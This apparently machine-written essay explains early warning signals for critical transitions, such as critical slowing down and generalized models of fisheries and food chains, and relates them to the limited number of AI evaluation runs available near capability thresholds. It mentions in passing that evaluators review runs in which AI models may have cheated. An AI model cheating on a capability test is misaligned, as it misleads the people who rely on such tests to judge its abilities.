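# Using structural models to reduce the observations needed for early warning, and the application to AI capability thresholds

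## Early warnings, capability thresholds and the cost of an observation

An early warning signal is a statistic that changes before an abrupt shift in a system, while the system still looks healthy. Ecologists look for these signals in lakes, fisheries and grasslands, where a collapse can be nearly impossible to reverse. The usual signals require more measurements than many field programmes ever collect. Knowledge of how the system works, such as which species live there, what eats what and where the losses go, can make up for some of the missing data. A claim of this kind about the form of a system, made before anyone sees the data, is called a structural assumption, and if it is true, less has to be estimated from the data.

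People who test AI models also have too few measurements. Developers and regulators want warning before a model can do something dangerous, but every test costs money and takes time. Ecology is a good place to begin because some ecological models are simple enough to check by hand.

### Critical transitions and critical slowing down

A critical transition is a sudden, lasting change in a system that occurs when a slowly changing condition passes a tipping point. Take a fish stock. The fish multiply until crowding holds them back, and the boats take a catch that rises with the stock and then levels off. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, simulated a harvested stock of this sort. Leaving out the random shocks, the stock $x$ changes at the rate

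$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right) - \frac{c\,x^2}{x^2 + h^2}$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate, $K$ the largest stock the environment can support, $h$ the stock at which the catch reaches half its maximum, and $c$ the harvesting pressure. The simulation used $r = 1$, $K = 10$ and $h = 1$, and raised $c$ slowly from 1 to about 2.68 over 1,000 time steps. For most of that time the stock shrank only a little, but at about step 970 it crashed.

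The tipping point lies at $c \approx 2.604$. Solving the equation on either side of it shows that the resting stock drops abruptly from about 4.8 to about 0.4. Easing the harvest slightly afterwards does not bring the fish back, because the stock recovers only once $c$ falls to about 1.8.

The stock rests where the growth curve crosses the catch curve. As harvesting pressure rises, the two curves become closer to parallel at the crossing, so a stock that a bad year has pushed below its resting level has less and less surplus growth to carry it back. This slower recovery from small disturbances, which begins well before the crash, is called critical slowing down. A small deviation changes in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of the system near rest. It is negative while the stock is stable and reaches zero at the tipping point. The typical recovery time is $1/|\lambda|$.

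Nobody can observe $\lambda$ directly in the field, but it affects the autocorrelation and variance of ordinary measurements. If the stock is measured once per time unit, each deviation from rest is a fraction $a = e^{\lambda}$ of the previous one, plus a new shock. That fraction is the autocorrelation at lag 1, the correlation between one reading and the next. If the shocks have variance $s^2$, the variance $V$ of the readings satisfies $V = a^2V + s^2$, so $V = s^2/(1 - a^2)$. As recovery slows, $a$ approaches 1 and the variance rises, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have died away. With the parameter values above, the formulas give the following.

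| Harvesting pressure $c$ | Resting stock | Recovery time | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance (shock variance = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 26 | 0.96 | 13.5 |

The variance rises late. In the simulation, $c$ reaches 2.0 at about step 600, when the variance has barely changed, and 2.5 at about step 895, about 75 steps before the crash.

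### Why the record has to be long and dense

Estimating a variance takes many readings, so measuring its trend takes several steps. The analyst first removes the slow decline of the stock, usually by fitting a smooth curve and subtracting it, because the decline would otherwise count as fluctuation. The analyst then computes the variance and autocorrelation of the remainder over a moving window of readings and tests whether they rise as the window advances. The readings also have to be close together. If the gap between them is much longer than the recovery time, each deviation disappears before the next reading, and the autocorrelation is near zero whatever the state of the stock.

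*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives a guideline of at least 30 to 50 observations per window. Shorter windows give less precise estimates of the variance. For $n$ independent, normally distributed observations, the standard error of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$ times the true variance, which is 38% of the true variance for 15 observations and 12% for 150. If the true variance is 1, 95% of estimates fall between 0.40 and 1.87 with 15 observations, and between 0.79 and 1.24 with 150.

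A warning requires comparing the variance in two windows, and each estimate has its own sampling error. With 15 readings per window, the later variance must be about three times the earlier one to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 1.4 times for 150 readings per window. In the table, the variance increases by a factor of about 2.5 between $c = 1$ and $c = 2.5$, by which point the stock is most of the way to collapse. A comparison using 15 readings per window would miss that increase more often than not.

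Real readings are less informative than this because they aren't independent. As the system slows down, each reading partly repeats the one before. At an autocorrelation of 0.83, 150 readings give roughly as much information about the variance as 28 independent ones.

The simulated fishery supports this. Dakos and colleagues had 970 evenly spaced readings before the crash and used windows of 485. Autocorrelation showed a clear upward trend (P ≤ 0.001), but the trend in standard deviation, the square root of the variance, was weaker (P = 0.073). This may be partly because the shocks in their model shrink along with the stock, which offsets some of the rise. These results came from a clean simulation of a system that they knew would collapse. An annual fish survey would take about 970 years to collect as many readings.

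Even a long record helps only with some kinds of collapse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that critical slowing down precedes transitions in which a slow change reduces stability. A system can flip without slowing down first after a single huge shock, or when a condition changes faster than the system can follow. Increasingly erratic weather can also cause a false alarm by raising the variance of a stock that is in no danger of collapse.

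Dakos and colleagues point to generalized models as one remedy for short records. In a generalized model, the researcher specifies which parts of the system affect which others but leaves the exact functions open. The equation above fixes every function, and few people would trust those exact functions for a real fishery.

### Evaluation runs and capability thresholds

The unit of observation in AI testing is the evaluation run, which is one attempt by one AI model at one task under a fixed set-up. The set-up includes the tools the model may use, the software that connects it to them, and a limit on how many tokens (word fragments) it may read and write. Many current tests involve agents, models that work through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what breaks. Some publications call a single attempt a "trial" or a "rollout" and use "run" for a pass through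 a whole set of tasks.

Evaluators do this partly to find out where a model stands relative to a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that a developer or regulator sets in advance as the point where stronger safeguards or other action are due. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. In AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein gave a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, as the point where concern about AI speeding up AI research would grow a lot. This is a rough example of a threshold, though Rein called it a heuristic and nobody is required to act on it.

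METR added 14 models to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* between August 2025 and May 2026, and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In the interview, Rein tentatively guessed that the horizon doubles every four months. At that pace, it would go from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months, and METR would add about eight models in that time if it kept up its earlier rate. Eight points are too few to estimate a variance trend. The AI series is also a rising curve with no resting level to fluctuate around, so the ecological statistics can't be applied unchanged, but the shortage of observations is common to both fields.

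Each of those points takes at least one to two weeks to produce. METR runs the model six times on every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These could in principle be finished in a day, but infrastructure fails, some tasks need repair, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

A single run often costs only a few dollars or less, so money is mostly a problem when many runs are needed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. Recent prices are of the same order. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), for example, 300 web tasks cost $166 with GPT 6.1 Sol (55 cents a task) and $386 with Claude Opus 5.5 ($1.29 a task). Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, paid $3.76 a task for Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting. Some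 task sets cost far more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a software benchmark whose problems include images costs over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one pass through PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500.

Cutting each run short saves compute but changes what is measured. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt, which for most benchmarks was 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past that limit, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A team that keeps its budget at last year's level may therefore understate each new model's capability by more than the one before, which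 is a problem for early warning. But testing with large budgets takes a lot of compute. In this study, one model's 1,000 attempts at 100 software tasks could use up to 30 billion tokens.

### Models, tasks and attempts

If shortening runs is risky, an evaluator can do fewer of them instead. The number of runs is the number of AI models tested times the tasks per model times the attempts per task. Halving any of these three halves the number of runs, but they differ a lot in what they cost and in what the evaluator loses by cutting them.

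Attempts are the easiest observations to add, since another one takes only computing time and some review, but they often add little information. METR reports that on tasks taking a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts were informative only for the last group. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds on half its attempts at the mixed tasks, and an evaluator can make 180 runs in total. Six attempts at each of 30 tasks would estimate the success rate on tasks of that kind with a standard error of 7.8 percentage points, while one attempt at each of 180 tasks would reduce the error to 3.7.

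That is a reason to cut attempts first, except when successes are rare. A model that can do something dangerous one time in ten will fail five times in a row in 59% of cases. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the related point that stopping early is most dangerous when a model seldom succeeds, since a single success may be what the test is meant to find.

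Running a task is only part of its cost. Someone also has to write it, check that the scoring works and, to measure a time horizon, pay skilled people to attempt it. Rein said in the AXRP interview that the human attempts for METR's main task set cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, possibly low hundreds of thousands, and that creating the tasks was harder and more expensive. Tasks that take weeks will cost even more. Using fewer tasks would save a team this work as well as the runs, but the team might leave out the kind of task on which a new model has suddenly improved.

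Outside evaluators often cannot buy access to more AI models. They have to wait for releases, and old models become unavailable. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, in part because some were no longer available. Developers can also test the intermediate versions they save during training, but this multiplies the cost. The Pythia family of research models has 2,464 such versions, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an estimate that testing saved versions may cost more than the original training. Skipping a model saves all of its runs but leaves a gap in the series, and a threshold may be crossed within that gap.

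The central question is which structural assumptions could replace which of these observations. An assumption about how performance grows with training compute might let a team predict the ability of a model it has not tested. An assumption about how tasks rank by difficulty might let the team infer results on tasks it has not run, or make one attempt at a task where METR makes six. Either assumption could be wrong, and a team that relied on it to test less would also have fewer results to help it notice the mistake.

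## Generalized models: a warning signal from partial knowledge of a system

Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, estimated the eigenvalue directly with generalized models, which leave the exact functions open, instead of looking for its effects on variance and autocorrelation. In their simplest test, they used 15 readings of a simulated population heading for extinction and a few assumptions about how births and deaths work. The estimated eigenvalue rose clearly before the population collapsed.

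The framework comes from Gross and Feudel, in *Generalized models as a universal approach* (2006). They argue that a system's structure is much easier to know than its exact functions. For example, an ecologist can say with confidence that the number of prey eaten depends on the numbers of predators and prey. The exact curve is harder to specify, because prey may form swarms and predators may change how they hunt. Yet even small changes in the curve's shape can decide whether a modelled food web is stable.

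The framework also applies outside ecology. Gross and Feudel's first example is a society of farmers, bandits and rulers, based on a model of the rise and fall of Chinese dynasties. The society's stability depends on quantities such as the typical length of a bandit's career and the share of farmers' losses caused by crime. A historian could roughly estimate these without choosing an equation for crime.

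### From a diagram to an eigenvalue

The modeller begins by listing the variables, such as the populations in a lake, and the processes that change them. Each variable then gets an equation made of gains and losses. Massing and Gross (2021), in *Generalized Modeling*, a survey of the method, give the example of a prey population $X$ and a predator population $Y$:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = S(X) - F(X,Y) - L(X), \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = G(X,Y) - M(Y)$$

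Here $S$ stands for prey births, $F$ for prey that predators eat, $L$ for other prey deaths, $G$ for the growth of the predator population from feeding, and $M$ for predator deaths. The equations already contain structural assumptions, although no function has a formula yet. For instance, they assume that prey births do not depend on the number of predators.

The next step is to linearise the equations near rest. Lade and Gross assume that the system works on two timescales. It recovers from small disturbances quickly, while some outside condition, such as fishing pressure, changes slowly. At any moment they can then treat the system as resting, or fluctuating around rest, at whatever level the outside condition currently allows. Close to that level every smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so the only thing that matters about each unknown function is its slope. The slopes go into a table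 called the Jacobian matrix:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} S_X - F_X - L_X & -F_Y \\ G_X & G_Y - M_Y \end{pmatrix}$$

Each subscript marks the variable that the slope is taken with respect to. For example, the top right entry is how much the growth of the prey population changes when the predator population increases slightly. A matrix for two variables has two eigenvalues, and each is the rate at which one pattern of disturbance grows or dies out. If both have negative real parts, the system returns to rest after any small disturbance.

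Stability can end in two ways. When a single real eigenvalue reaches zero, the resting state usually merges with an unstable one and both disappear. This is called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation, and the harvested fish stock in the previous section collapses at one. A complex pair of eigenvalues describes an oscillation. When the pair's real part reaches zero, the oscillation stops dying out, which is called a Hopf bifurcation. In a model that moves in yearly steps, stability ends when an eigenvalue's absolute value reaches 1, because the eigenvalue is the factor that multiplies a disturbance at each step.

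The remaining steps are to estimate the slopes from short segments of data, calculate the eigenvalues, and repeat both as new readings come in. Lade and Gross raise a warning when at least one eigenvalue shows a clear trend towards the boundary, but they do not set a numerical cut-off for "clear".

Because a generalized model leaves its functions open, nobody can use it to compute where a resting state is or to simulate the system over time, as Massing and Gross point out. A warning from such a model therefore doesn't show what follows the transition, and an ecologist who wants to know whether the stock will halve or vanish needs a conventional model.

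### Between statistics and simulation

In their workshop slides *Early warning signals of intermediate complexity*, Lade and Gross (2012) place their method between two types of forecasting tools. Variance and autocorrelation require a time series but almost no knowledge of the system. Detailed simulations, such as the global circulation models used in climate science, require nearly complete knowledge but let the modeller compute the tipping point directly.

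Few ecologists have a simulation they could trust that far. Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, note that fitting one requires data that include several past collapses, and such data are rare in ecology. They instead assume as little as possible, and split the movement of a time series into a predictable part, the drift, and a random part. The slope of the drift at equilibrium is approximately the eigenvalue, so in principle the method can estimate the eigenvalue without any knowledge of births, deaths or predators.

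In practice the drift is very hard to measure. Brock and Carpenter simulated a lake over as many as 10,000 time steps. When they repeated the simulation 1,000 times, cutting each series off before the transition, the estimates of the drift varied much more than those of the random part. They explain that measuring more often within the same period improves the estimate of the random part, but a precise estimate of the drift requires a longer record. A fishery manager with 15 years of data would therefore have to wait for more years of data.

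Newer methods estimate the whole Jacobian from data. *Predicting Instabilities in Transient Landforms and Interconnected Ecosystems* (2025) describes two. The S-map fits a local linear model at each point of the time series, using the most similar points elsewhere in the series, and averages the largest eigenvalue over a moving window. Dynamic mode decomposition fits a single linear model to each window. Both have to estimate every interaction from the time series. Lade and Gross argue that a generalized model leaves less to estimate because its structure already fixes part of the matrix. Some of the remaining numbers, such as a species' life expectancy, may also be known from other studies.

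### Births, deaths and one assumption

The method is easiest to follow for a single population. Lade and Gross write

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = B(X) - M(X,\mu)$$

where $B$ is the birth rate of the whole population, $M$ its death rate, and $\mu$ an outside condition that slowly pushes deaths up, such as a spreading disease or the loss of habitat. Suppose the population is at rest, so that births equal deaths, and a small disturbance $x$ moves it away. Births change by $B'x$ and deaths by $M'x$, where the prime denotes the slope with respect to $X$. The disturbance therefore changes at the rate $(B' - M')x$, which gives

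$$\lambda = B' - M'$$

After a small drop, the population grows back if deaths fall by more than births, and keeps shrinking if births fall by more.

Yeakel, Stiefs and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized modeling of ecological population dynamics*, write the same result in percentages. Let $s$ be the percentage change in births when the population changes by 1%, and $d$ the same for deaths. Economists call such numbers elasticities. Then $\lambda = \alpha(s - d)$, where $\alpha$ is the death rate per individual, which at rest equals the birth rate per individual. The population is stable when $d > s$. Faster turnover (a larger $\alpha$) speeds up the recovery or decline but doesn't affect which one occurs.

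This form makes it easy to check whether a model allows a collapse at all. In the logistic growth model, births are proportional to the population and deaths to its square, so $s = 1$ and $d = 2$ whatever the other parameters are, and the population never reaches a tipping point. Lade and Gross therefore require a model whose structure permits the transition of interest, since otherwise the analyst could not anticipate it.

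To get $\lambda$ from field data, they need the population and the birth rate at each reading. (Deaths would do in place of births.) The rest is a mixture of arithmetic and assumption:

| Quantity | How Lade and Gross obtain it | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Population $X$ and births $B$ | Measurement | The counts are accurate |
| Slope of births, $B'$ | Change in births divided by change in population since the last reading | Births depend on the population alone, so the outside condition leaves the birth curve where it is |
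| Deaths, $M$ | Births minus the growth of the population | No animals enter or leave the area |
| Slope of deaths, $M'$ | Deaths divided by population | Deaths are proportional to the population |

The last row is needed because deaths depend on both the size of the population and the spread of the disease. Between two readings the population has shrunk and the disease has spread, so the change in deaths mixes both effects. But if deaths are proportional to the population, $M = mX$, then the slope is $m = M/X$, which a single reading is enough to find. The value of $m$ may change from one reading to the next, since Lade and Gross assume only that a population twice as large would have twice as many deaths under the same conditions.

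### The published simulation in numbers

To test the method, Lade and Gross generated data from a model whose equation they did not use in the estimation. Lade and Gross (2011) printed it in a preprint of the same paper. It is based on an example from Yeakel and colleagues:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \frac{20X^2}{1+X^2} - mX + \text{noise}, \qquad m = 7.5 + 0.2t$$

Births rise with the square of the population when it is small and level off at 20 when it is large. The quadratic rise produces an Allee effect, meaning individuals do worse when few others are around, for example because they can't find mates. The death rate per individual, $m$, rises steadily.

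At rest, births equal deaths, so $20X/(1+X^2) = m$. The stable solution is $X = (10 + \sqrt{100 - m^2})/m$, and it exists only while $m$ is at most 10, a value that the death rate reaches at $t = 12.5$. Putting this population into the slope of the birth curve and subtracting $m$ gives the true eigenvalue:

$$\lambda = -m\sqrt{1 - (m/10)^2}$$

At $t = 0$, a 1% drop in the population reduces deaths by 1% but births by only 0.34% (elasticities of 1 and 0.34), so the population recovers quickly. By $t = 10$, the same drop reduces births by 0.69%. At the tipping point, it reduces both births and deaths by 1%, so the population has no tendency to recover.

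Now take two successive readings, one time unit apart, and leave out the noise. A numerical solution of the equation gives a population of 1.4941 and births of 13.8125 at $t = 9$, and a population of 1.4096 and births of 13.3041 at $t = 10$. The estimates at $t = 10$ are then

$$B' \approx \frac{13.3041 - 13.8125}{1.4096 - 1.4941} = \frac{-0.5084}{-0.0845} \approx 6.02$$

$$M \approx 13.3041 + 0.0845 = 13.3886, \qquad M' \approx \frac{13.3886}{1.4096} \approx 9.50$$

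$$\lambda \approx 6.02 - 9.50 = -3.48$$

The true value at $t = 10$ is −2.97. It was −3.48 at about $t = 8.8$. The estimate therefore lags by a little over one time unit and makes the population look safer than it is.

The estimated slope of deaths, 9.50, is correct. All of the error is in the slope of births, which should be 6.53. A little over half of the error arises because two readings give the average slope of the birth curve between the old population and the new one, and the curve gets steeper as the population falls. The rest arises because the population lags behind its resting level, which has already dropped to 1.38. Lade and Gross accept some loss of accuracy from using only current and past readings, because a difference centred on the present would need the next reading, which would delay the warning.

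The same calculation at other times shows the lag growing:

| Time | Death rate $m$ | Resting population | Actual population | True $\lambda$ | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 2.22 | 2.23 | −4.96 | −5.12 |
| 7.5 | 9.0 | 1.60 | 1.62 | −3.92 | −4.26 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.38 | 1.41 | −2.97 | −3.48 |
| 12.5 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0 | −2.05 |
| 13.5 | 10.2 | none | 1.00 | none | −0.96 |

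The upward trend is easy to see, but at the tipping point the estimate is still −2.05. It becomes positive only with a reading at $t = 14.5$, when the population is down to 0.59 and falling fast. Lade and Niiranen (2015), in *Generalized modeling of empirical social-ecological systems*, warn that estimated eigenvalues may never turn positive before a fold, because in real systems the fast and slow timescales are not far enough apart. An analyst who waits for the estimate to reach zero will probably wait too long, so there is good reason to act on the trend.

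To see how much of this result comes from the data, the analyst can drop the assumption about deaths and estimate their slope in the same way as that of births, from the change between $t = 9$ and $t = 10$. This gives a slope of 5.96 instead of the correct 9.50, and an eigenvalue of about 0.05, as if the population were already at the tipping point. The estimated eigenvalue is also nearly zero at $t = 0$. While the population stays close to rest, births and deaths are almost equal, so they fall together as the resting level drifts, and their apparent slopes are almost the same. The slow decline alone therefore contains almost no information about stability, but it becomes informative once the analyst assumes that deaths are proportional to the population.

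Keeping births and deaths separate matters for the same reason. Massing and Gross advise against merging gains and losses into one net growth term because, although the equation would be shorter, the merged term is much harder to interpret. In this example, it would also be close to zero at every reading.

The simulation included random shocks, but they have little effect on the estimate. A typical shock leaves the population about 0.04 above or below its expected level at $t = 10$, which changes the estimate from −3.48 to −3.51 or −3.45. Births shift along the same curve when the population does, so two readings still give a fair estimate of the curve's slope.

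Counting errors are much worse. Overcounting the births at $t = 10$ by 1% changes the estimate to −5.15, lower than at the start of the simulation, while undercounting them by 1% changes it to −1.81. The change in births between readings is less than 4% of the total, so a 1% error in the total is more than a quarter of the change. Lade and Gross acknowledge that relying on differences makes their method sensitive to poor measurements. Their 15 observations were exact values of both the population and its births, which few field teams could obtain.

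### Why the population outlives its resting state

In the simulation, the resting state disappears at $t = 12.5$, but Lade and Gross report that the population does not start to change rapidly until about $t = 13.5$. This lag is called bifurcation delay.

There are two reasons for this. First, the population has been trailing its resting level, and at $t = 12.5$ it is still 1.16, while the resting level has fallen to 1. Second, it then passes through a region where births nearly keep up with deaths. At $t = 13$, a population of 1 would have a birth rate of 10 and a death rate of 10.1, so it would shrink by only 0.1 per time unit. In the noise-free solution, the rate of decline is 0.12 at the tipping point and 0.20 at $t = 13.5$, then rises steeply to 0.34 at $t = 14$ and 0.96 at $t = 14.5$.

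*Tipping points near a delayed saddle node bifurcation with periodic forcing* (Zhu, Kuske and Erneux, 2014) gives a formula for the length of the delay. Close to a fold, any system of this kind behaves like $dx/dt = a - x^2$, which has a resting state as long as $a$ is positive. If $a$ falls at a steady rate $\varepsilon$, the collapse is complete when $a$ reaches about $-2.34\,\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For the simulated population, $x = 5(X-1)$, $a = 12.5 - t$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, so the formula predicts that the fall ends at about $t = 14.8$. This fits the numerical solution fairly well, although the formula is meant for much slower changes. If the death rate rose at an eighth of the speed, the delay would last twice as long, but the death rate would climb only a quarter as far past 10. Random shocks can shorten the delay or tip the system before it reaches the fold.

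The delay leaves some time to act. Lade and Gross, following earlier work on fisheries, note that managers may still prevent a collapse after the tipping point if they reverse the change soon enough. Suppose they bring the death rate back to 9.5. At that rate a population above 0.72 recovers, and a smaller one dies out. The population is 1.00 at $t = 13.5$, so restoring the rate then saves it. By $t = 14.5$ it has fallen to 0.59, which is too small to recover.

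### Two rules for building the model

Lade and Gross give two rules for choosing the variables and processes of a generalized model. One is to include few enough unobserved processes that the analyst can infer their size by balancing the equations. Each variable has one equation, which can supply one missing quantity. In the single-population example, births and the change in population were known, so the equation gave deaths. If animals also moved in from elsewhere, the same data would give only deaths minus arrivals, and the analyst would need a count of arrivals too.

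The other rule concerns processes that depend on several variables. Two successive readings give one equation for the change in a process. If the process depends on two variables, that equation contains two unknown slopes, so the analyst needs outside knowledge about one of them, such as the assumption that deaths are proportional to the population.

A food chain of three species, which Lade and Gross also tested in simulation, shows how the rules work in a larger system. Plants grow at a rate $A$, herbivores eat them at a rate $G$, predators eat the herbivores at a rate $H$, and the predators die at a rate $M$:

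$$\frac{dX_1}{dt} = A(X_1) - G(X_1,X_2), \quad \frac{dX_2}{dt} = G(X_1,X_2) - H(X_2,X_3), \quad \frac{dX_3}{dt} = H(X_2,X_3) - M(X_3,\mu)$$

The analyst measures the biomass of the three populations and the predators' death rate, then calculates the other rates from the top of the food chain down. The predators' consumption, $H$, equals their deaths plus the change in their biomass. The herbivores' consumption, $G$, equals $H$ plus the change in herbivore biomass. Plant growth equals $G$ plus the change in plant biomass.

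The Jacobian for three variables has nine entries. Two are zero because predators and plants do not affect each other directly, and the other seven are combinations of six slopes, since the same feeding rates appear as a loss in one equation and a gain in the next. Three of the six slopes follow from assuming that predator deaths are proportional to predator biomass and that twice as many herbivores or predators eat twice as much. That leaves three slopes to estimate from differences between readings, compared with nine entries for an analyst without the model. Lade and Gross think later versions of the method could do without some of these assumptions, though this would probably require more time-series data.

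## How much data the structure saves and what happens when it is wrong

When Lade and Gross tested their method on a single population, they assumed that deaths were proportional to population size, which was true in the simulation. Their assumptions about the food chain were also true of the equations that generated the data. Their fishery test was closer to real conditions because they deliberately used a generalized model that differed from the simulated system.

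### A fishery surveyed once a year

The data came from a detailed fishery model that other researchers had developed from whole-lake experiments. Large predatory fish eat small plankton-eating fish, and the small fish eat the predators' young. While the predators are plentiful, they keep the small fish scarce, so enough of their own young survive. If anglers take too many predators, the small fish multiply and eat so many of the young that the predator population collapses.

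Lade and Gross recorded three numbers at the end of each simulated year: the adult predators $A$, the small fish $F$ and the catch $Q$. Their generalized model moves in yearly steps:

$$A_{i+1} = (1-m)(A_i - Q_i) + rA_i - C_i, \qquad F_{i+1} = F_i + R - D_i$$

Here $m$ is the share of adults that die of causes other than fishing, and $r$ is the number of young per adult that would mature by the next year if nothing ate them. $C$ is the number of young lost to small fish and to adults of their own species. $R$ is the number of small fish that arrive from hiding places, and $D$ is the number lost, mostly to predators. The simulation tracked the young as a separate population and followed events within each year, but the generalized model did neither.

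Balancing the equations gives $C$ and $D$ for each year. Lade and Gross assumed that the catch is proportional to the number of adults and that losses of small fish are proportional to their number. They also assumed that $C$ grows with the square of the number of adults, because adults produce the young and also kill some of them. That left two slopes to estimate from changes between years, the effect of small fish on $C$ and the effect of adults on $D$.

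The values of $m$, $r$ and $R$ had to come from outside the time series. Lade and Gross supposed that a manager would estimate $m = 0.4$ and $r = 1.1$, whereas the simulation's effective values were 0.5 and 1. $R$ would be harder to measure, so they narrowed its range using the fact that the fishery was stable at the start. Any $R$ below 0.1 or above 1.5 would have made the model unstable in the first ten years, and they chose 0.9. Every combination of the three values that made the model stable at first also gave a warning later, so knowing that the fishery was initially stable replaced much of the fieldwork otherwise needed to estimate them.

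As harvesting increased, one eigenvalue approached 1, the stability boundary for a model that runs in yearly steps. Lade and Gross judged this signal similar in quality to a variance signal that used many readings within each year, though it possibly came too early. The variance they calculated from year-end counts alone, in 15-year windows, rose only during or after the collapse. This is a weak comparison because a variance estimated from 15 readings is very imprecise, but a manager who can survey a lake only once a year has no better variance signal.

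The generalized model required less frequent sampling of the lake than the variance signal, but it needed more kinds of data. It used three series and three numbers from other sources, while the variance signal used only one series, the count of small fish. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the extra data cost compared with more frequent sampling. Many fisheries already keep catch records, so the extra series may cost little.

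### A food chain that begins to oscillate

In the food-chain simulation, the death rate of the top predators rose steadily until the three populations began to oscillate widely and then died out. Lade and Gross estimated three eigenvalues from smoothed data. Two formed a complex pair whose real part rose towards zero, the sign of a Hopf bifurcation, well before the oscillations began. An ecologist would therefore have known to expect oscillations, which a rise in variance alone would not have shown.

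The remaining eigenvalue was very noisy and sometimes positive, which taken literally would mean the system was already unstable. Lade and Gross left it out of the analysis because they believed it reflected the plants' response to fluctuations higher up the food chain.

The equations in their preprint support that decision. With the printed parameters, the resting state loses stability at about $t = 30$, when the true value of the excluded eigenvalue is about −38. The plants were in no danger because they returned to rest within a small fraction of a time unit. They recovered so fast that their numbers mostly tracked the herbivores, so the readings contained little information about the slope of plant growth.

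But Lade and Gross knew how their simulation would end. Under their rule, one eigenvalue is enough for a warning, so a field ecologist who saw a warning in only one of three eigenvalues would need a reason to ignore it. The ecologist could decide in advance to distrust the eigenvalue of any species that recovers in much less time than the sampling interval, but that again requires outside knowledge of how quickly each species recovers.

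### Tests since 2012

In the abstract of their 2011 preprint, Lade and Gross say that the method "can significantly reduce" the time-series data needed for a robust warning. In the published abstract, they say only that it "may reduce" the data needed under appropriate conditions. They still conclude that the method needed significantly less data in the cases they studied, but they leave a thorough statistical comparison with the older methods to future work. All three of their simulated systems were heading for a transition, so the tests could not show how often the method raises a false alarm.

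*Regime shifts in a social-ecological system* (Lade, Tavoni and colleagues, 2013) tested the method on another simulation. A community shares a resource such as a fishery, and those who harvest modestly ostracise those who take too much. As conditions change, cooperation suddenly breaks down and the resource collapses. The paper measured the strength of each warning with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a signal that rises at every step and around 0 for one without a trend. Tau was 0.76 for the generalized-model eigenvalue and 0.86 for the standard deviation of the share of cooperators, which requires only one series.

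The eigenvalue therefore had no advantage here, although it needed six series, including the difference in income between cooperators and the rest. Lade and colleagues sampled the simulation at every time unit for all the methods, so the comparison can't show whether the eigenvalue would have worked better than the other methods with sparse data. Encouragingly, they found that the signal was not sensitive to the elasticity they assumed for the effect of the resource on that income difference. They deliberately set it to 0.5, when the simulation used 0.2. They call the results preliminary and say that false alarms and missed detections, among other things, still need to be tested.

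The most substantial use of generalized modelling on field data in this line of work is a study of cod in the Baltic Sea. The stock reached record levels around 1980, stayed high for several years and collapsed in the late 1980s. Lade and Niiranen describe a model of the fishery with over 100 parameters, covering the fish, the fishers' decisions, the fleets and the subsidies. Specialists in ecology, politics, economics and sociology first drew a diagram of what affected what. The modellers then set the parameters from catch records, diet data, income figures and, where they had only qualitative information, judgement. They gave wide ranges to the few parameters without any evidence, such as 0.5 to 2 for an elasticity.

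The model was stable during the boom and unstable at the start of the collapse, as it should have been. It also suggested that the fish populations may have been unstable on their own during the boom, and that the fishers' behaviour steadied them. Lade and Niiranen call the change in stability strong support for the model. That seems generous, since a model could pass two such checks for the wrong reasons. However, they also compared the predicted direction of the collapse with what happened to other stocks, such as sprat.

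The cod study is much weaker evidence that the model can give early warning. Lade and Niiranen estimated the eigenvalue for only two periods, and they already knew the outcome. They deliberately avoided other periods of the collapse because the fishery was not near a resting state then. Without a series of estimates leading up to the collapse, nobody can say how many years of warning the model would have given. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that most published applications of early warning signals also analyse past transitions in hindsight, and they call for tests in real time.

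Gross later worked on a method that uses a different kind of structure. Barter, Brechtel and colleagues (2021), in *A closed form for Jacobian reconstruction from time series*, start from a known relation between the Jacobian $J$, the covariances of the fluctuations $\Gamma$ and the strength of the random shocks $D$:

$$J\Gamma + \Gamma J^{T} = -2D$$

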